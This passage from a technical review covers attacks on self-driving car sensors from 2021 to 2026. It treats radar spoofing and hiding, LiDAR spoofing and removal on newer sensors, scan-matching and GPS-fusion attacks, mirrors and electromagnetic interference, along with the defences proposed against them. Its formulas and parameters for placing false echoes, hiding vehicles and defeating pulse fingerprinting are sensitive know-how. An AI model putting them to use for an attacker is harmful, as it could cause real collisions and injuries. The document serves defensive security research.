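where p is a point as the sensor measured it, n is the moment of measurement and t(n) is the car's estimated movement relative to a reference moment. If the estimate contains an error e(n), every point measured at that moment shifts by e(n). An error that stays constant during the scan moves the whole scene together and leaves the shapes intact. One that varies moves neighbouring parts of the scene by different amounts, so a parked car may come out bent or broken up.

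*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposed using GPS spoofing to cause such errors without sending any laser pulses. Because the corrected scan is a mathematical function of the trajectory, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector can calculate which small changes to the trajectory will do the most harm.

They tested this on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, with the PointRCNN detector. Without an attack, the detector's average precision for easily visible cars was 47.4%. Position errors of at most 10 centimetres reduced it to 11.7%, and errors in both position and rotation reduced it to 0.2%. The changes also cut a second detector's average score over ten types of object from 35.4% to 14.8%, although the team had not designed them for that detector. Its score for pedestrians fell from 66.9%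 to 18.6%.

Random errors alone were almost as damaging as the optimised attack. Random position noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres reduced PointRCNN's precision to 17.0%, only about five percentage points higher than under the optimised attack. The detector was evidently very sensitive to any jitter in the correction, perhaps because its training data had already been cleaned of such distortion.

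The experiment did not test whether GPS spoofing could cause this jitter, because the team altered the trajectory directly in software. NuScenes provided labels only twice a second, so the team also assumed that each scan took 0.5 seconds instead of the actual 0.05, and changed the trajectory at 100 points within it. According to the 2020 study, Apollo receives GPS data once a second and inertial data 200 times a second. At those rates, a 0.05-second scan would contain about ten inertial readings and usually no GPS reading, so an attacker could hardly shape the trajectory that finely through GPS.

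Li and colleagues partly addressed this with a smooth version of the attack, in which the position error follows a simple curve. This version reduced precision to 12.5%, nearly as low as with the jagged version. A smooth error is more physically plausible, but it would still have to change by centimetres within a single scan.

Zhang and colleagues raised a different objection in 2025. The attack calculates its changes from the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. This is a serious problem for the optimised attack. Random errors require no LiDAR data and could still cause harm, but the attacker would need a way to get them through the fusion filter and into the motion correction.

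Zhang and colleagues also proposed a simpler way for a position error to spread. A car estimates the movement of other vehicles relative to its own, so an error in its own position shifts the paths it estimates for all the others. They again inserted errors in software, shifting the car's position by less than a metre in a single nuScenes scene, and ran standard software for detection, tracking and prediction. In the example they show, the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

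### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Position fusion has received much less attention than object detection. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of 53 papers, found that localisation accounted for at most 6.2% of the components studied. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The underlying design remains in use: *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) still describes localisation as a Kalman filter that combines GPS with inertial data, and lists GPS spoofing among its weaknesses. (Researchers have also attacked the LiDAR side of localisation directly, with lasers.)

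Newer work on GPS spoofing concentrates on avoiding detection. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) considers vehicles that compare GPS with their inertial sensors. The proposed attacker mounts a device with an inertial sensor on the vehicle, measures the vehicle's movements and adjusts the false signal to match. Unlike FusionRipper, this attack requires physical access to the vehicle. A car that also matches LiDAR scans to a map would still have an independent check on its position.

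*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites FusionRipper and a later attack on fused localisation, Ghost Navigator. It warns that a false track can evade fusion filters entirely if it matches the vehicle's real movements and follows the road network, and it proposes a learned detector that uses camera images. LD³ would probably miss such a track too, because the two distances it compares agree as long as the false position stays in the middle of a lane on the map and the real car stays in the middle of its own lane, even if the car is on the wrong road.

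## False and hidden objects in radar data, 2021–2026

An attacker may need only one strong echo to create a false car in radar data, whereas a false car in a LiDAR scan takes dozens of points in a convincing pattern. Car radar measures direction so coarsely that a real car may appear as only a few points. Even "4D" imaging radars, which also measure height, typically produce sparser and less complete point clouds than LiDAR, according to the review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The attacker also doesn't need to aim as precisely as with a laser, because a car radar covers its whole field of view at once.

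The harder part is producing a signal that the radar will register as an echo. The radar mixes the incoming signal with its own outgoing sweep, so the attacker's sweep must climb at nearly the same rate to produce a steady difference frequency. If the radar's frequency climbs by 10 MHz per microsecond for 30 microseconds and the attacker's climbs 1% faster, the difference drifts by 3 MHz during the sweep. The false echo is then a faint smear across 45 metres of apparent distance instead of a peak.

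### Copying a known sweep

If the sweeps match, the attacker sets the false distance by choosing the delay. An error of 20 nanoseconds moves the object by three metres. To set a false speed, the attacker shifts the phase a little further with each sweep, as a moving object would:

Δφ = 4π·v·T/λ

Here v is the false speed, T the time from one sweep to the next and λ the wavelength. With a wavelength of four millimetres and a sweep every 30 microseconds, a speed of 10 m/s requires a step of 54 degrees.

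Tracking software can check whether an object's measured speed agrees with the change in its distance. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single rogue radar to falsify both consistently, so the check catches only attacks that leave the two mismatched. The check also delays the response because the software needs several frames. According to Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, Komissarov and Wool sent their signal to the victim radar through a wire rather than over the air.

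*Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) had already described an over-the-air attack on a moving car. The researchers knew the radar's waveform in advance and transmitted from the roadside while a Lincoln test car drove through a parking lot at about 10 mph. Their equipment could reliably spoof the car's 60 GHz radar from up to 26 metres away.

The team fed only the radar's detections into the Apollo software, leaving out the car's cameras and LiDAR, which could have shown that the obstacles were false. With a false obstacle 13 metres ahead, the software decided to stay stopped after a traffic light turned green. In another scenario, at 50 km/h, it decided to brake hard for a false obstacle 27 metres ahead.

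### When the attacker doesn't know the sweep

An attacker who doesn't know the radar's waveform has to estimate its slope and timing, then keep correcting for clock errors and both vehicles' movement. Graff and Humphreys (2023) developed methods for this in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* and tested them in simulation. The task resembles the signal matching in Humphreys's 2008 GPS attack.

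Vennam, Jain and colleagues, in *mmSpoof*, avoided most of the timing problem by returning the radar's own signal. Their device receives the sweep, shifts its frequency by Δf and sends it back. Since the radar calculates distance from a frequency difference, the apparent distance changes by

Δd = c·Δf/(2S)

where S is the slope of the sweep. With the slope in the first example, raising the frequency by 1 MHz makes the device appear 15 metres closer. A plain delay could only make it appear further away, which was the limit on Petit and colleagues' LiDAR relay.

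The frequency shift also changes the phase between sweeps, which changes the apparent speed. Phase repeats after a full cycle, so many different shifts produce the same speed. The attacker can therefore set the distance with a coarse adjustment and the speed with a fine one. If the radar stops transmitting to check for false signals, the reflection stops too.

The team tested the device against a commercial 24 GHz radar mounted on a vehicle, at ranges of up to 100 metres, with stationary and moving vehicles. The latest car radars work at 76 to 81 GHz. Vennam suggested to Tech Briefs that a high-resolution radar could pick up several reflections from the attacker's car and identify the true one.

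In *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023), the attacker observes six of the victim radar's frames, each a burst of up to 256 sweeps, before generating new sweeps. Observing six frames takes about 0.2 seconds at 33 frames a second. In simulations of typical 77 GHz radars, 90% of the successful false objects appeared within 1.3 metres of the intended distance.

The physical prototype ran at only 1.5 GHz and was tested against a home-made radar that could not separate objects less than six metres apart. In 90% of trials, it placed the false object within 9.7 metres of the intended distance. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes these attacks as high-precision, which is fair for the simulations but not for the prototype.

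### Hiding a real car

MadRadar can also hide an object by exploiting the fixed test that compares each cell of the radar data with its neighbours. Suppose the test reports a target when a cell has more than ten times its neighbours' average power. A car with a power of 100 among neighbours averaging 2 passes the threshold of 20. If the attacker adds a power of 13 to every cell in this area, the neighbours average 15 and the threshold rises to 150. The radar then misses the car because its cell has a power of only about 113.

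This works less well on nearby cars, which are often the most urgent to detect. The power of a car's echo falls with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out both on its way to the car and on its way back. In the simulations, with the attacker 75 metres away, targets became much harder to detect only beyond about 25 metres.

In a road test with a stationary radar and attacker, a car driving away at about 9 m/s disappeared from the radar data at 50 metres, as soon as the attack began. In a later test, the attacker's car pulled away at 13 m/s while the car carrying the radar followed at 4.5 m/s. The attack hid the real car and added a false one, making the car ahead seem to be approaching. The team analysed the recorded radar data afterwards and gave no success rate for these road tests, which did not involve other sensors or driving software.

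Yan and colleagues hid a cart from a stationary Tesla in 2016, and *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reported using noise to hide an object from automotive radars at 76 to 78 GHz. Hunt and colleagues later removed an object from a radar's view and believed they were the first to do so.

### Why a false direction is harder

A single attacker can change the distance and speed of a false object, but the signal still arrives from the attacker's direction. If a transmitter stands three metres to the side of a car's path and 26 metres ahead, a false vehicle at 40 metres would appear along the same line, 4.6 metres to the side and probably in the next lane. An attacker driving in the victim's lane doesn't have this problem. Hunt and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already in the direction where the false object should appear.

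Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues used two transmitters to create a false object between them. At first the radar detected two objects, because the signals had different phases and so different apparent speeds. When the team synchronised the transmitters, which were at −10° and +7°, the radar detected one object at 4°. Their formula gives −1.5°, the average of the two directions, so unequal signal strength may have affected the result.

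Synchronising separate transmitters this precisely is very difficult on a road, so the team developed a version using related noise signals. They could move the false object from 3° to 7° by changing the signals' relative power. At 40 metres, an error of 6° makes a vehicle appear about four metres to the side, enough to place it in another lane. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* also reports creating several false objects at chosen angles.

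A designer could detect an attack from the way the false vehicle appears to move. As a car approaches a single roadside transmitter, the transmitter's direction changes, so a false vehicle that is supposedly far ahead appears to slide across the road. At 30 m/s, observing this for half a second leaves 15 metres less for braking. Rejecting all objects that share a direction would be worse, because real cars in the same lane often line up.

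### Randomised sweeps

A radar can also make its signal harder to copy. Sun and colleagues gave each sweep a random starting phase. The radar sets the phase, so it can correct for it in real echoes, but an attacker's copy has the wrong phase and smears out. Random starting frequencies also defeated the attack.

The team gave no figure for the loss in performance, but randomising the starting frequency reduces the radar's resolution if it has to stay within a fixed band. With one gigahertz available, reserving 200 MHz for random starting points leaves 800 MHz for the sweep, and the smallest separation the radar can resolve grows from 15 to 19 centimetres. Random phases avoid this loss but require extra processing.

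Neither method would necessarily stop Vennam and colleagues' device, because the device returns the radar's own randomised signal. Randomising the slope of the radar's sweep might work better. If the slope varies by 10%, a false shift of 15 metres varies by about 1.5 metres, which would blur the object. The device re-estimates the sweep periodically, but that wouldn't help if the slope changed with every sweep.

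Hunt and colleagues tested a defence that randomised the start time of each frame, which they said no commercial radar supported. The start times varied by up to about three microseconds either way, which could move a false object by 450 metres, so the attacker could not place one accurately. But the attacker could still hide a real car by spreading the interference over about 1,000 metres of apparent distance. Interference this broad should be easier to notice than the narrow patch in the original attack, though noticing it would not reveal the hidden car.

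Sun and colleagues also tried fingerprinting, which looks for changes in the statistics of the received signal. They trained a model on 3,000 normal signals, and it detected 98.9% of 3,000 spoofed ones. They did not report how often it raised an alarm on new, normal signals. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would produce an alarm about every three seconds.

### Surfaces that mislead a neural network

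Many newer radar detectors feed a map of echo strength by distance and direction into a neural network. Zhu and colleagues, led from the University at Buffalo, found that such a network relied heavily on echoes from a few areas of a car. They covered some of these areas with small metal surfaces tilted at different angles. The surfaces send no signal of their own, so the attacker does not need to synchronise with the radar.

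The tilt controls how much of the radar signal each surface returns:

A = ε·A₀·exp(−θ²/2σ²)

A₀ is the amplitude of the incoming signal, and θ is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar. The constants ε and σ depend on the surface. If θ is twice σ, the returned amplitude is 14% of its maximum. In this white-box attack, a computer searched for the arrangement that most reduced the network's confidence in detecting the car across many simulated backgrounds and viewing angles.

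For the road test, the team mounted a 77 GHz radar on the front of a Lincoln and drove it towards a target car, from 20 metres away to two. They made 40 approaches without the surfaces and 40 with them, in four places that the optimisation had not included. The network detected the target in 95% of frames without the surfaces and 7% with them. With the surfaces in place, it never detected the target from more than eight metres away. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop, so detection at eight metres would be too late. The test did not cover distances over 20 metres, where a car at higher speeds would need to start braking.

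The same method reduced detection of a pedestrian from 89% to 5% of frames. Surfaces designed for the first car also hid a different sedan in 88% of road-test frames, but hid an SUV in only 38% of simulated frames. The original design succeeded 50% to 72% of the time against three other neural networks.

Metal boards hid the car far more often when their positions and angles were optimised. Two randomly tilted boards hid it in 7% of frames, barely more than the 5% the network missed without an attack, while two optimised boards hid it in 30%. An active spoofing method from 2021 hid it in only 15%, because it added a strong false echo without changing the pattern of reflections from the real car. Zhu and colleagues concluded that neural networks resist active spoofing better than simpler processing does. But they tested only one active method, inserted it into recorded data, and measured whether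 it hid a real car, so the result doesn't show whether a network would reject a false car.

To defend against their own attack, they retrained the networks to use echoes from more of the vehicle. In simulation, this cut the attack's success rate on the main network from 92% to 34%, and the rates on three others fell to between 30% and 46%. They did not report whether retraining made the networks worse at detecting ordinary traffic.

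All of these attacks targeted radar alone, whereas self-driving cars usually combine it with cameras or LiDAR. That should make the attacks less effective, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a car may have to rely on radar in fog. The later study *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports using two small objects to hide a vehicle from cameras, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

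### Imaging radar and learned reconstruction

Developers of imaging radar are now using neural networks earlier in the processing. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* describes networks that learn from LiDAR data to remove false radar points or fill in missing ones. One of them, R2LDM, generates a dense point cloud from sparse radar data.

A network that learns to remove stray reflections from radar data might also remove a crude false echo. But one that learns to complete a car from a few radar points might do the same with a few false points, giving the detector a much more convincing object than the attacker sent. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* cites a 2025 conference paper on attacks at a later stage, which fool the classifiers that label radar point clouds.

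## LiDAR attacks on newer sensors and moving vehicles, 2023–2026

After 2017, researchers tried nearly all their laser attacks on one LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give the pulses an identifying mark. Manufacturers added these features to keep the LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and nobody had measured how well the features stopped an attacker. Nor had anyone shown a laser attack working on a car at normal speed, as the fastest target had moved at about 5 km/h.

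### Nine sensors compared

Sato and colleagues tested three older Velodyne LiDARs and six newer ones from other manufacturers. They measured how a real laser could alter the sensors' point clouds, then simulated the same effects on five neural-network detectors of the three main types (cell-based, point-based and mixed). They also compared five versions of the PointPillars detector, each trained on a different dataset.

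On the VLP-16, the improved spoofer placed more than 6,000 points across about 80° of the sensor's view, compared with the 200 points that earlier studies had assumed. The points could form a car, a person or text. Individual points typically missed the intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between frames.

Six thousand points are more than enough to imitate a nearby car in full, so the 2020 defences CARLO and SVF can't rely on fake cars having few points.

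The VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors on which an attacker could place points in a chosen pattern. The other two Velodyne models fire several pulses at once in different directions. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so on the VLP-32c, which fires two pulses at a time, every false point appeared with a duplicate at the same distance. The attacker could still inject 9,711 points into that sensor but could not control the pattern they formed.

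Five of the six newer sensors randomise their timing, and the sixth marks its pulses. The team reported how many points it injected into the sixth sensor and four of the others, from 28 on the Ouster OS1-32 to more than 19,000 on the Livox Horizon. The Ouster's low count is weak evidence about its defences because the sensor uses a different wavelength from the attacker's laser.

### Random timing

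To place false points in a pattern, an attacker relies on the VLP-16's steady firing rate, as Shin and colleagues did in 2017. Timing randomisation makes the sensor fire slightly earlier or later than the attacker expects. Each false point keeps its direction but lands at an unpredictable distance, so the shape of a fake car breaks up into scattered points.

The amount of randomness varied a lot between sensors. The RoboSense Helios's intervals typically deviated by 5 nanoseconds, while the Horizon's were spread evenly over a 300-nanosecond range, up to 150 nanoseconds from the middle. Under the LiDAR distance formula, d = c·t/2, these deviations give a typical error of 0.75 metres for the Helios and a maximum of 22.5 metres for the Horizon. Sato and colleagues give the same formula but list 1.5 and 45 metres. Their distances for the other three sensors are also about twice what the formula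 gives, so they probably forgot to halve them. They used the larger distances in their simulations, so their results may overstate the protection that randomness provides, especially for the Helios.

In those simulations, a false car without timing errors fooled the five detectors, all trained on the KITTI dataset, in 80% to 100% of scenes. Against the five randomising sensors, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector.

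The choice of training data made an even bigger difference. With randomisation, the attack succeeded 10% of the time against the PointPillars version from Baidu's Apollo software and 16% against one trained on Waymo's data, compared with 90% against one trained on Lyft's data and 100% against one trained on nuScenes. The last two versions could detect a car from only ten points, so even scattered points were enough to trigger them. The team also counted a detection as a success if it overlapped the intended position at all.

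### Pulse fingerprinting

The Hesai XT32 appears to send a pair of pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them as a fingerprint, and accept only echoes with the same gap. Sato and colleagues inferred this from the sensor's signals because Hesai does not publish the details. An attacker who doesn't know the current gap can match it only by chance, and random pulses produced just 113 false points.

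These few points were still enough to inject a false car. When the team kept only 100 randomly chosen points of the car, the success rate fell by just 3% on average. This agrees with the 2020 finding that patterns of more than 60 points fooled detectors most of the time.

Fingerprinting was much better at preventing removal, cutting the simulated success rate by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16. If an attacker can displace 100 of a nearby car's 2,000 points, the other 1,900 stay in place.

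A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match, but eye safety limits how much light the sensor can send. If the sensor splits each measurement into N pulses, each pulse gets 1/N of the power, and the range falls by a factor of about √N. A LiDAR with a range of 200 metres would reach about 100 metres with four pulses per measurement. Randomising the timing doesn't reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

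### Why removal still worked

The best earlier removal attack, from *You Can't See Me*, moved an object's points so close to the sensor that it discarded them. The attack required precise timing, so it failed on all the newer models. Sato and colleagues found a removal attack that works without predicting the sensor's timing. They sent pulses more frequently than the sensor did, so that a false pulse arrived during almost every measurement in the affected area. When the false pulse was stronger than the real echo, the sensor recorded the false pulse instead.

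The false pulse arrives at a random moment, so the sensor records the point at a random distance. An attacker can't create a convincing fake car this way, but can scatter the points from a real one so that they no longer form its shape. Varying the sensor's timing does little to prevent this, since the attacker's timing is already random.

The attack displaced 78% of the points in the affected part of the VLP-16's view, 80% on the Horizon despite that sensor's strong randomisation, and only 2% on the XT32. In an outdoor test with a laser and five cars, Apollo's detector missed all five cars for more than ten seconds.

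The team then simulated the attack on a car that Apollo was driving towards a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. Without an attack, the car did not hit the vehicle in any of ten trials. When the removal started 18 metres or more from the vehicle, the car hit it in all ten trials with the Helios and with the two older sensors tested. The Helios still detected the vehicle in occasional frames, but not often enough to prevent a collision. With the XT32, the car did not hit the vehicle at any starting distance.

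Choosing training data involves a trade-off. The networks that had been easiest to fool with false cars were also the hardest to hide real cars from, because they could recognise a car from the few points that remained.

### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could keep a laser on a fast-moving car. The 2024 study, by an overlapping team, had not tested this. On a straight, flat private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The spoofer was at the roadside, ten metres from the pedestrian, and tracked the LiDAR automatically from up to 110 metres away.

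The team made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. They first used the Horizon, which randomises its timing, with the manufacturer's own detector. At every speed, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away, and it was no less effective at higher speeds.

The researchers also tested a stronger version of the attack on the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. If the sensor accepts gaps between pulses that are only approximately right, a dense enough stream of pulses will always contain a matching pair. A laser overheats if it fires that fast all the time, so the attacker fires at full speed only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden. The attacker must know roughly how the sensor scans, but not when it will fire each pulse.

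The table compares the detector's normal miss rate with the share of frames in which the attack hid the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The normal miss rate is 100% minus the pedestrian detection rate the paper reports without an attack.

| Distance from pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
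| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The result is strong for the Horizon, where the detector found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres in every frame without an attack and in very few with one. On the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, its 50% "success rate" was no higher than the miss rate without an attack, so there is no sign that it had any effect. Under 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian more often without the attack than with it. The team attributes the weaker short-range results to the spoofer sometimes failing to detect the LiDAR's light, which it needed for timing.

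A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. If a pedestrian in the lane becomes visible at that distance and the car takes half a second to respond, it travels 8.3 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. With the AT128, a car that detected the pedestrian at 30 metres could barely stop in time, although a detector that misses half the frames might well delay the response.

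These tests made fingerprinting look less secure than it had a year earlier. In a separate outdoor test, the stronger attack hid a parked car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. The same sensor model had prevented every collision in the 2024 simulation. A third sensor with fingerprinting, the Livox Mid-360, could be attacked without the stronger method.

The team also injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, using the older VLP-32c sensor. An average of about 1,000 false points appeared when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, compared with about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. The team reported only the number of points, not whether a detector recognised an obstacle.

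### Trials with driving software in control

Sato and Suzuki's team also tested a small research vehicle with a VLP-32c LiDAR, driven by the open-source system Autoware. Autoware found obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points, without a neural network. No driving software controlled the car in the 60 km/h tests.

For the removal test, the team put an inflatable model of an SUV in the vehicle's path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of the model. Under attack, it drove into the model at no more than 5 km/h, a limit the team had set to avoid damage. In the injection test, the vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h, stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

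These demonstrations show that both types of attack can change how a real vehicle drives. The team gave no success rate for them, and the vehicle's LiDAR had neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting. The team considers the same outcome very likely at higher speeds, but the test site was too small to try it. Combining the 60 km/h result with the Autoware result is plausible, though a commercial car would also have cameras, radar and its own safety checks. The team notified companies developing highly automated cars before publication, but the paper reports no replies.

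### Where scan matching is weak

Researchers have also used lasers to attack scan matching, the part of localisation that relies on LiDAR. Scan matching usually works even when part of the view is blocked, and earlier attempts to disrupt it by adding random false points had caused little sideways or forward error.

Its weakness is that a flat surface fixes the car's position in only one direction. A wall beside the road shows how far the car is to the left or right, but looks much the same as the car moves along it. Leaving out rotation, the software chooses the shift t that minimises

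E(t) = Σ (nᵢ·t − rᵢ)²

For each point i, nᵢ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and rᵢ is the remaining gap between the two scans in that direction. The solution depends on the matrix

H = Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ

which adds up how strongly the points constrain each direction. Suppose 900 points lie on walls along the road and 100 on a building facing the car. In this simple case, H has a value of 100 for forward movement and 900 for sideways movement. If one of the building's points is wrong by a metre, the forward estimate shifts by 1/100 of a metre, or one centimetre.

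If an attacker removes 95 of the building's 100 points, the same error shifts the estimate by 20 centimetres. If the attacker removes all 100, the scans match at any position along the road. The attacker has to affect only one part of the view, provided that part contains all the points that matter.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to score how vulnerable each place along a route is to spoofing. SLAM, or simultaneous localisation and mapping, is the process by which a vehicle builds a map while working out its position on it. The score is high where the points that fix the position in the weakest direction are concentrated in a sector that one spoofer can cover. Open areas tend to score high, while streets with buildings on all sides score low because surfaces outside that sector still fix the position.

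In simulation, removal attacks caused an average position error of 1.1 metres when the spoofer was placed at random and 14.1 metres when the score was used to choose its location. With a false wall, the error rose from 0.7 to 11.0 metres. Most places therefore seem to have been much harder to attack than the selected ones. But a low score didn't guarantee safety, since injection caused an average error of 7.7 metres for one program, KISS-ICP, in a group of places that the team considered safe.

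They then attacked a real ground vehicle carrying a VLP-32c sensor. The removal attack caused errors of 8.4 metres with KISS-ICP, 6.1 metres with A-LOAM and 4.2 metres with hdl_localization, a program that matches scans to an existing map. Injection caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres respectively, so the paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres for all three programs applies only to removal. Injection had been more effective in many of the simulations, but the real spoofer could produce points in only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers.

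Even the smallest of these errors is large for a car. The team cites an earlier estimate that a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway. However, the test vehicle relied entirely on LiDAR for its position, and the team limited the sensor's range to 50 metres to create more variation in the score. This limit hid distant buildings that might have helped the software locate the vehicle. A car that also used satellite positioning and inertial sensors would have other evidence of its position, as do the fusion systems that FusionRipper attacked by spoofing GPS.

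### A moving wall in a feature-rich place

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on scan matching in places with plenty of buildings or other features. Earlier injection attacks injected a curved wall at a fixed distance. The software mostly ignored this wall because its points gave conflicting evidence about direction and it changed little between scans. The new attack injects a flat or corner-shaped wall and keeps changing its distance, so the false points all support the same wrong movement.

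Suppose a car is standing still and 100 real points correctly show no forward movement. If 300 false points shift by half a metre between scans, an unweighted average gives

(100 × 0 + 300 × 0.5)/400 = 0.375 metres

of false movement, and the next scan adds more. Real software limits this by rejecting points that have moved too far to match. The false wall therefore has to move far enough to cause an error but not so far that the software rejects it.

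In simulations at 100 places on each of three campus routes, the fixed wall caused an error of at least three metres in 22.8% of cases, compared with 87.2% for the moving wall. Two of the three localisation programs combined LiDAR with inertial data, so this type of fusion did not prevent the attack.

The physical test took place indoors, using a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor. The attack caused errors of at least three metres in almost 100% of runs of all three programs. This rate comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random starting conditions, so it shows that the programs failed consistently on those recordings, but not that 100 separate physical attacks would succeed.

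The attack also requires placing points in a chosen pattern, so it depends on the weakness that Sato and colleagues had found only on the VLP-16. Nagata's team expects timing randomisation and fingerprinting to limit the attack.

### An inertial check on the LiDAR position

In the same paper, Nagata and colleagues proposed a defence called ISD-SLAM. It keeps a separate estimate of the vehicle's movement from inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser cannot affect. The software compares this with the movement that scan matching reports:

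D = w₁·E_direction + w₂·E_speed

E_direction and E_speed are the differences in direction and speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and continues from the inertial estimate. When the attack ends, the software restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

Combining sensors had not stopped the attack, but this defence keeps the inertial estimate separate from the false LiDAR data. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the errors caused by the attack. It also prevented the sharp rise in position error that the attack otherwise caused.

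ISD-SLAM can replace the LiDAR position only for a short time, because inertial errors accumulate. With the accelerometer error from the earlier GPS example, an inertial sensor alone would drift by half a metre in ten seconds, which is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. Wheel sensors would slow the drift considerably.

The team tested the defence only in simulation, against an attack that causes large errors quickly. An attacker who knew the threshold might shift the position more slowly and avoid the alarm. The team found it hard to choose good weights for a route not known in advance.

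*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, which is to look for the attack in the LiDAR's raw signal before the sensor turns it into points. However, Nagata and colleagues note that commercial LiDARs usually don't make this signal available. ISD-SLAM, by contrast, needs only sensors that many vehicles already have.

### Mirrors

Timing randomisation and fingerprinting help a LiDAR reject pulses from other devices, but a mirror sends back the sensor's own pulses. If a pulse hits a mirror five metres away and then a wall seven metres from the mirror, the echo returns along the same path. The LiDAR calculates the point's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it records a point 12 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing.

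A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. If the deflected pulses reach the road and return to the sensor, the resulting points can look like more road surface, leaving no gap in the data that might reveal a problem.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects with an Ouster LiDAR on a Kia Soul. In the removal test, the car stood still four metres from a 50-centimetre traffic cone, with a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried, and Autoware's map marked the cone's position as free. The mirror had to stand in front of the cone, so it was itself an obstacle that the LiDAR failed to detect.

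To create a false object, the team put mirror panels at the corner of a junction. With two panels, Autoware's neural network detected an object of unknown type. With four, it classified the object as a car with 65% confidence, and with six, with 74% confidence. When Autoware was driving at 8 km/h, it stopped for the false object, either before the turn or by braking hard partway through it, depending on the angle of the mirrors.

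The team also simulated the false object in front of a car with another car behind it. The first car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the second car ran into it. This happened in all three reported mirror arrangements, including one that produced only about 25 false points. Software added the points using a model fitted to the outdoor measurements, so the collisions are less direct evidence than the real car's stop.

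A thermal camera could help detect these attacks. In the team's images, the mirror in front of the cone was visibly cooler than the road, and the place where the LiDAR falsely detected a car was no warmer than its surroundings. The contrast would be weaker in hot weather, and a parked car with a cold engine might also be hard to distinguish from the road.

### Electromagnetic interference

A strong radio signal can disturb a LiDAR's electronics even though the sensor measures light. The sensor's wires and circuit tracks act as small antennas and pick up unwanted voltages. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on five LiDARs and found several effects, which varied with the part of the sensor they disturbed.

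Interference in the receiver can alter the measured distances or create false echoes. The team produced more than 16,000 false points on a VLP-16, forming a wall almost all the way around the sensor, and could also produce the shape of a pedestrian. The interference can also disturb the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own temperature and other conditions. The LiDAR then behaves as if it had a fault and may discard its data or shut down.

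All five sensors lost points, but only two lost the entire point cloud. Two shut down and needed a manual restart, but only when the antenna was within half a metre. Distance errors of up to 10 centimetres did little harm in a simulation, where five detectors kept at least 92% of their normal average precision.

An antenna doesn't need the careful aim of a laser, but its range was much shorter. In the stationary tests, the team could hide a car from up to 5.5 metres away. They also hid the attacker's own car from a VLP-16 on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h, in 87.2% of frames when following the vehicle and 83.5% when it turned past them, always within about four metres. They didn't report how often the detector missed the car without interference in these runs, although a detector should normally find a car that close.

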